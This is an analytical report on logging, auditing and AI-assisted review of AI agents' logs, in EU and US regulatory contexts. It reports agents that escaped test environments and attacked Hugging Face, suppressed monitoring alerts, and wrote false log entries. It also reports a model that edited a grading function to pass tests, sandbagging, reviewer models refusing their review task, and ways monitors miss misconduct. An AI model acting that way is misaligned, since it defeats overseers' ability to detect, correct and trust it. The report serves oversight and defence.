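Once the authority has a usable export, an analyst must match the applicant numbers in the log to ages in the employer's files and find the step where older applicants lost points. Someone who knows databases and has the provider's instructions might do this in a week, but a lawyer working alone probably could not do it.

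By then, the entries about Nowak may no longer exist. The six-month minimum for keeping them ended on 10 July, four days before the request, and the logging articles do not require companies to suspend deletion after an incident. The AI Office's new power to extend retention would not apply, because the case falls outside the Office's remit. The authority would still receive almost all the entries from mid-January onwards, which should be enough to find the cause, but Nowak would lose the best evidence of what happened in one particular application.

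Alabama's subpoena dealt with this risk by ordering OpenAI not to destroy relevant documents. For any document that no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. On the day it first hears of an incident, an EU authority could ask a company to preserve its logs, before deciding which records it needs. In the example, a one-page letter on 21 June would have saved Nowak's entries if the companies had complied.

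### The deployer's own staff

The employer's personnel officers can check a rejection the same day, without a legal request. They also know how to recognize an unusual decision, which an outside analyst has to learn. The Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

However, the EU has relaxed a broader duty that would have supported this one. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding. According to the amendment's recitals, the change was made because the stricter duty was a burden, especially for smaller companies. An employer might reasonably conclude that an optional online course is enough.

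Independence is the harder problem, because the officer who notices the pattern may have recommended the agent or may work for the manager who did. Reporting the fault means stopping a system that the department relies on and telling an authority that the employer may have broken the law. It would help if somebody outside the department, such as an internal auditor, chose a few cases at random each month and could report directly to senior management.

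Technically skilled staff can still fail to see a problem in time, as OpenAI found in July. Agents may also interfere with the warnings that staff depend on. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A deployer should therefore keep its alerts in a system that its agents cannot change.

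### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the US administration's term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose parent company SpaceX appears in later accounts. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

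- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. In December the companies agreed that each would hire an auditor by 31 December and aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

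Neither the four layers nor the deadlines include a right to see agents' logs. An auditor probably could not do the job without those logs. To judge whether monitoring detects agents that leave their test environment, for example, the auditor has to compare the alerts with what the agents did. But a company could withhold the logs, offer only a summary of its monitoring, a demonstration and interviews with staff, and still truthfully say that it had hired an auditor.

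Financial auditors, like AI auditors, are paid by the companies they audit, but in many countries the law gives them a right to see the company's accounting records. An AI auditor has only the rights in its contract. The contract should therefore let the auditor choose transcripts from a full list of runs and read them unredacted. Otherwise the company could hand over an unrepresentative selection, like OpenAI's first set of Hugging Face transcripts.

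The fourth layer is the accord's most promising feature for logs because the auditor reports to somebody who can order changes. Of the six conditions, the accord provides for examination and action but leaves access to negotiation. It also covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models, so a lender or employer that uses an agent built on one of these models does not have to hire an auditor.

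### Logs as evidence in court

California began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November the state sued the company for unfair business practices and public nuisance.

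California and OpenAI are in dispute over access to records. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. These allegations concern incident information in general, not agent logs specifically.

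These are allegations, and OpenAI describes its conduct differently. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company points to its published reports and says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. But if the state's account is correct, three researchers whom OpenAI invited to its offices saw far more of its records than the state, which can issue subpoenas. A legal right to obtain logs may therefore give a state little access until a judge enforces it.

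The complaint also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a warning is worse than missing one, and stored logs can help a court decide which happened if the company also recorded who opened them. Even an unread log can prove that a warning was available, so a company may read its logs more carefully or keep as few as the law allows.

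A court also has to decide whether a log is reliable. Alabama's subpoena requires an employee to swear that the documents are authentic and that none have been falsified or altered. If an agent writes false entries in a transcript, like some of those in the Hugging Face case, the transcript could be authentic, meaning it is the file OpenAI's software saved, and still be wrong about what the agent did. The employee could honestly swear that the file is authentic but would need other records to be confident that its entries are true.

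Conversations with chatbots have already led to legal action. Florida opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of a gunman who killed two people at a university, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI relies on their son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. In both cases, people read the records closely because they already knew whose records they wanted.

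Agent logs are harder for private claimants to get than chat histories. A user or a relative can often open a chat history, but Nowak has no copy of the recruitment agent's log and may not know that one exists. EU equality law would partly make up for this, because once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The pattern of 60 invitations would probably be enough to shift that burden, if Nowak could obtain the figures. The employer would then need the log for its own defence, and deleting it could weaken its case.

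Missing records can also count against a company when an agent causes physical harm. Under new EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company does not disclose it, the court can presume that the product was defective. The rules cover injury and property damage, so they might help a worker hurt by an agent-controlled machine, but not a rejected applicant.

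### Are a few readers enough?

Sceptics argue that logging duties will be symbolic because so few officials can read the logs. Suppose a national authority has five analysts who each need four weeks per investigation, so that together they can complete about 60 a year. If 6,000 companies in the country use high-risk agents, each has about a 1% chance of being investigated in any year. Most companies would never be investigated and could treat logging as paperwork.

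One reply is that an authority can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose an employer claims that a person approves every rejection, but 1% of rejections have no approval. If an analyst picks 300 rejections at random, the chance of finding at least one without an approval is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Checking one line in each case might take two minutes, so the sample would take ten hours. To have the same chance of finding a fault that affects one rejection in a thousand, the analyst would need a sample of about 3,000.

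This is a strong reply for simple rules, but it assumes the analyst has a complete list of rejections, chooses the sample and can find the approval in each log. Without common fields, the analyst would first have to work out how each provider records an approval. Sampling is also less useful for problems nobody has thought to look for, because finding them requires reading whole runs.

Deterrence depends on the size of the fine as well as the chance of an investigation. If a company saves €50,000 a year by keeping poor logs and has a 1% chance of being caught each year, the fine must exceed €5 million for the expected cost to outweigh the saving. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for large companies that break their duties on high-risk systems. But the only fine for faulty derivatives reports in 2024 was €90,000, which at a 1% chance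 of being caught would be an expected cost of €900 a year.

Private lawsuits don't require public analysts, because claimants and their lawyers read the logs. Lawsuits also increase what companies might have to pay, although it is hard to predict by how much. California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million people misled by the company's safety claims, the figure would be $2.5 billion. Lawsuits are least useful against harms that victims cannot see, such as a biased ranking, and public inspection matters most for those harms.

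The sceptics are probably right about the first years of the Act, when many authorities will be new and logs will come in many formats. After that, five analysts could be enough to check a few important rules across a whole industry, if they don't try to read everything. They could publish the rules they intend to check, such as that a person must approve each rejection, and ask every company for the same fields. A company that expects this check has a reason to record those fields accurately, even if it is never checked.

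## Using AI to review agent logs

Even a well-staffed company or authority can read only a tiny share of its agents' logs. Software can select which logs people read, and AI models can now read whole runs and answer questions about them, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation. Automated review makes the volume manageable, but it misses some bad runs and raises false alarms. When serious misconduct is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones by a hundred to one.

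### From raw logs to a short list

Suppose a company wants to know whether its purchasing agents split orders to stay below the €500 approval limit. A review of their logs would usually go through six steps:

1. Convert: software puts the logs into a common form, so that "amount" in one agent's log and "value_eur" in another's become the same field.
2. Apply fixed rules: a program flags every payment over €500 that has no approval.
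3. Score: a language model reads each run, answers a written question such as "Did the agent divide one purchase to avoid approval?", and gives a score with the lines that support it.
4. Group: software puts similar cases together. If 300 flagged runs all come from one badly worded instruction, a person can judge them as one problem.
5. Select: people receive the highest-scoring runs, plus a few random ones that the model passed.
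6. Feed back: the people's verdicts show where the question was unclear or the threshold too low, and the company adjusts both.

The fixed rules run before the model because they take little compute and give the same result every time. Kainan and Hershman propose running them as "policy as code", in which a program compares fields in the record with a declared policy. For instance, it can check whether the agent's model is on an approved list or whether the record names a human reviewer. They acknowledge that comparing fields cannot determine whether a change to a program meets a requirement written in prose.

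Such rules can catch some order-splitting. A rule that adds up each day's payments to one supplier would catch €480 and €470 paid on the same afternoon, but would miss the same sums paid to two suppliers. A model might detect that both payments were for parts of one projector system. But it might also give a different answer when run on the same log again, which makes its findings harder to defend in a dispute.

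The feedback in the last step should go to the reviewer, not into the agent's training. Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, which made it mention its shortcuts less often. Training an agent to avoid a reviewer's alerts could have a similar effect.

Tools for this work already exist. Docent, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, lets users search a collection of transcripts by asking a question in plain language, then groups the results. Inspect Scout, from the UK's AI Security Institute, searches transcripts for patterns and uses models to answer questions about them. Its users can compare the results with labels assigned by people. Each tool's accuracy depends on the question the user writes and the model they choose, so a company has to measure accuracy separately for each question it asks.

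The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has tried using AI to detect market abuse and is working on tools that national supervisors can share. Shared tools would also suit the authorities that enforce the AI Act, since an authority with one or two analysts could hardly build and test its own AI reviewer. But a fault in a shared tool would affect supervision in every country that used it.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

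In March 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, and that serious cases reached a person within 30 minutes. Four months later its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report on the attack, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running at the time. The 99.9% figure covered coding agents, and the attack came from an evaluation. A nearly complete monitoring figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which agents the company counted.

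The company has since widened the system. It now covers all internal traffic from the coding tool Codex and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four automated layers, followed by a human response:

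- probes, which look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity;
- a model that reviews conversations and tool use;
- an agent that investigates further, using transcripts and system records;
- a final automated investigation.

OpenAI tested the system on a simulation of the July attack. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but this test is weak evidence about the next attack, because developers can adjust a monitor to an incident they already understand.

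A live case in September is better evidence. A model found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began to look three minutes later, and the company then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning. This is a large improvement on July, when OpenAI had stored the records but nobody acted on them. Still, it is one incident, and we can't tell from response times how many others the monitor missed or how many false alarms the staff had to clear.

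Few deployers could copy the whole arrangement. Probes need access to the numbers inside a model as it runs. Companies that rent a hosted model do not have that access, and ordinary logs do not contain those numbers, so most overseers will have to rely on text for now. Henry argues that such readings would be valuable because agents can edit what they write, and notes that the published investigations of the attack do not mention any. But Henry quotes researchers at Google DeepMind, who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques for reading a model's internals work poorly on long, complex agent runs.

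### How accurate are AI reviewers?

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires logs with known correct answers. METR published such logs in 2025. They came from its own tests, and people had labelled some of them for misconduct. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, gave these logs to five models, including GPT-6 Astra, and compared the models' verdicts with the labels.

When the threshold was set so that each reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent runs, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives more exact figures: GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and individual reviewers caught between 71% and 81% of the sandbagging.

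Some of the reward hacking was easy to recognise. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program in Rust. Instead, it edited the grading function so that every submission would pass, and explained in its reasoning why this would work. All the reviewers caught this, but they missed some less obvious cases. An agent that cheats without describing it would presumably be harder to catch.

The sandbagging figures are less certain because the examples were artificial. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage a task and then removed the traces of that instruction from its reasoning. An agent that sandbags without being told to might leave more or fewer clues. All these runs came from technical tests, so the rates may not apply to a lending or recruitment agent.

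Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A company that upgrades its reviewer should check that the new model still reviews the logs, because the list of findings will be empty whether the model stopped reviewing or found nothing.

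### Why most alerts can be false

OpenTools reports that the study's results correspond to 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so two in five alerts are real. That ratio depends heavily on how common misconduct is. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs, 3,000 false alarms would mean 60,000 innocent runs, and about one run in 30 would have been bad. Serious misconduct by a deployed agent is probably much rarer.

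Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents complete a million runs, of which 100 are seriously bad. An AI reviewer catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags only 1% of the others:

| | Bad runs | Innocent runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| All runs | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The reviewer raises 10,094 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them are real. At ten minutes per alert, a person would need about 1,680 hours to check them all. The reviewer is reasonably accurate by the standards of Hall and Thompson's tests, but innocent runs outnumber bad ones by 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among the innocent runs produces far more false alerts than real ones. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in those tests, the same million runs would produce about 50,000 alerts and more than 8,000 hours of work.

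The usual measure of accuracy would not reveal the problem. This reviewer judges 99.0% of runs correctly, but a reviewer that never flagged anything would judge about 99.99% correctly. A company should instead report the share of bad runs its reviewer catches and the share of flagged runs that are actually bad.

A list of alerts may still be worth reading even if 99% of them are false. At 10,000 tasks a day, a million runs take 100 days, so the company would get about 100 alerts a day. Three people could review them in 17 hours of combined work and would find roughly one bad run a day. If they spent the same 17 hours reading random runs at an hour each, they would find a bad run about once every 590 days. However, they may stop paying attention to the alerts, because they would see an average of 105 false alarms for each real one.

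A second stage can reduce the load. Suppose another reviewer examines all 10,094 alerts before any person does, and keeps 90% of the real ones. The result depends mostly on how many false alarms it also keeps:

| Arrangement | Alerts for people | Real alerts | Share real | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 10,094 | 95 | 0.9% | 1,682 |
| Second stage keeps 2% of false alarms | 286 | 86 | 30% | 48 |
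| Second stage keeps 50% of false alarms | 5,085 | 86 | 1.7% | 848 |

In the better case, one person could do the work in eight days, but the number of bad runs missed would rise from 5 to about 14.

If a second reviewer is a model similar to the first and rereads the same text, whatever misled the first will often mislead the second. A second review works better when it uses evidence the first did not use. For example, after an alert about a possibly unapproved payment, software can check the approval system. OpenAI's investigating agent consults system records as well as the transcript.

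Computing costs also matter. The Hugging Face investigation cost $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, reviewing a million runs would cost $300 million. However, those transcripts were unusually long, and the money also paid for analysing the message board and for repeated questions. A 15,000-word run is at most a fiftieth as long as a million-token transcript, and routine review reads most runs only once. Speed was also a constraint, and Hall and Thompson note that the investigators' limit had to rise from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

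### Estimating how common a problem is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where an overseer must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. That seems right for common faults. An overseer who knows the reviewer's error rates can correct for them:

share of bad runs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

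In the example, this gives (1.0094% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%) = 0.01%, the correct figure of 100 runs in a million.

But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimate for rare faults. If the true rate is 1.1% and the overseer believes it is 1%, the same formula gives about 1,160 bad runs instead of 100. For a fault that affects 10% of runs, such as a skipped field in an order form, the same error changes the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%. So an authority could use automated review to compare how often twenty companies' agents break a minor rule, but not to rank the companies by their rarest and most serious failures.

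### Shared blind spots and missing events

An AI reviewer may miss an agent's mistake because it makes the same one. If the agent misreads a policy to mean that two small orders need no approval, a reviewer built on the same model may misread it the same way and pass the run. The investigators in the Hugging Face case warned that their methods would not have worked if the AI readers had been deliberately deceptive. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model is too lenient towards other models from the same company.

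A second AI reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches bad runs the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 5% of bad runs and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% of bad runs, but if they miss the same runs, the figure stays at 5%. Choosing a model from another developer is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and so may miss the same runs. An older or smaller model from the same company is not necessarily independent either, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones.

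A reviewer cannot flag an event that is missing from the log. Suppose the harmful action was not logged in 20 of the 100 bad runs. A reviewer that catches 95% of the other 80 finds 76, so its true catch rate is 76%, although a test on complete logs would still show 95%. Automated review should therefore start by comparing the log with an outside record, as Zhao recommends, and treat any unmatched payment as an alert.

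Kainan and Hershman suggest a stricter response for software. Their proposed system checks the record of an agent's work before a company deploys the resulting code, and blocks the code if the record is missing or fails verification. This gives developers an immediate reason to keep logging working. The system would suit work that can wait, such as a software release, but not a payment that an agent has already made. It also would not detect a single missing event in an otherwise valid record.

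### Who checks the reviewer?

A company can test its own reviewer, as OpenAI does with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring as one of three methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and the company acknowledges that each has shortcomings.

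Outsiders have checked OpenAI's monitor in depth once. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, who could see the company's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and who interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new weaknesses. They mainly studied what share of the agents' activity the monitor covered and whether agents could switch it off. These are good priorities because even an accurate monitor can't catch problems in runs it doesn't review.

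This check had limits that other companies' audits are likely to share. It covered the system as of 21 July, but not the changes then under way. The full 61-page report went to OpenAI's staff, so the public has to rely on a summary. A review this deep also requires access that a company can refuse.

Zhao's conditions for claims about an agent's test results could also apply to an AI reviewer. The company should name the exact system and version it tested, compare its results with a trivial method's, and let someone repeat the test. For the purchasing agent, a trivial method might flag every run with two payments on one day. If this catches as many split orders as the AI reviewer, the company doesn't need the AI reviewer to find them. Even a sound result may not hold in another deployment, so a lender should not rely on a catch rate measured on coding agents.

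### Proposals for making logs easier to review

AI review weakens one argument for machine-readable formats with fixed fields. A model can usually work out that "value_eur" means an amount of money, so an authority no longer needs separate software for each company's logs. But a model can misinterpret a field, and it can't supply one that the company never recorded. Checking logs against fixed rules and linking one log to another still require exact fields. A short list of required fields covering identifiers, times, amounts, recipients and approvals would provide most of the benefit of a fixed format, and companies could describe everything else in their own way.

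Standard queries would go further, by fixing the questions as well as the fields. Kainan and Hershman list five kinds of question that a record should answer:

- which models, tools and other components affected an outcome;
- whether the agents followed policy;
- whether they worked on the task they were given;
- whether they had seen the documents they needed;
- who was responsible, and whether a person reviewed the result.

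An authority could send every deployer the same query, such as "How many rejections had no human approval in October?", and receive a count from each instead of large numbers of personal records. It would have to trust each company to run the query honestly, but could check by requesting the full logs of a few random cases. This method best suits the first and last kinds, because they depend mostly on fixed fields. Each company's reviewer might judge differently whether an agent kept to its task.

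Another proposal is to keep logs longer where the risk is higher. The period should depend on how serious a possible harm is and how long people take to discover it, so a recruitment agent's logs should be kept longer than those of an agent that books meeting rooms. Saving money is a weak reason to delete text logs, because a million runs of 15,000 words each take up only about 90 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Screenshots and attached files would add much more. Privacy is a better reason to delete. Keeping only the runs that an AI reviewer flagged would be a mistake, because the five bad runs it missed would be among the first deleted, and nobody could find them after a complaint.

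Incident-triggered reporting sends an authority or the public the records that somebody already has a reason to read. The AI Act requires it for serious incidents, and some developers also do it voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose concerning behaviour by its models, and came with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Like a bank's suspicious activity reports, these reflect a person's judgement, so they are likely to be more useful than routine logs. But they depend on the company noticing a problem and, under a voluntary framework, choosing to publish it. A legal duty to report would be stronger if it also required companies to keep the related logs once they discover an incident.

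### Planting known violations

None of these proposals would show whether anyone notices misconduct in practice, and neither would reading a random sample of unflagged runs when misconduct is rare. In the example, the nearly 990,000 unflagged runs include 5 that the reviewer missed, so a sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of including one of them.

An auditor can measure how often AI review leads to action by planting violations. Suppose the auditor mixes 100 realistic logs of a purchasing agent improperly splitting an order into the real logs, without telling the staff. The software flags 95. Tired staff dismiss 30 of those as false alarms, and 5 more reach a manager who does nothing. Only 60 of the 100 violations lead to action, although the company could truthfully advertise that its software catches 95%. The test also shows where to spend money, since a better model could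 prevent at most 5 of the 40 failures.

A small test can give a misleading detection rate. If the overseers find all 20 planted violations, they could still be missing up to about 14% of such cases, at the 95% confidence level. If they find 95 of 100, the true detection rate is probably between 89% and 98%. The auditor should also vary the violations, because staff and software may learn to recognise the auditor's style. Even a varied set contains only the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought of.

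Planted logs don't test whether the system records activity properly, because the auditor supplies complete entries. To test both the recording and the review, the auditor could have an agent attempt a forbidden payment in a copy of the system that moves no real money, then check whether the attempt appears in the log and whether the review flags it. In either kind of test, the auditor should keep the list of planted cases outside the company's systems, so that nobody can look them up and no court later mistakes one for a real event.
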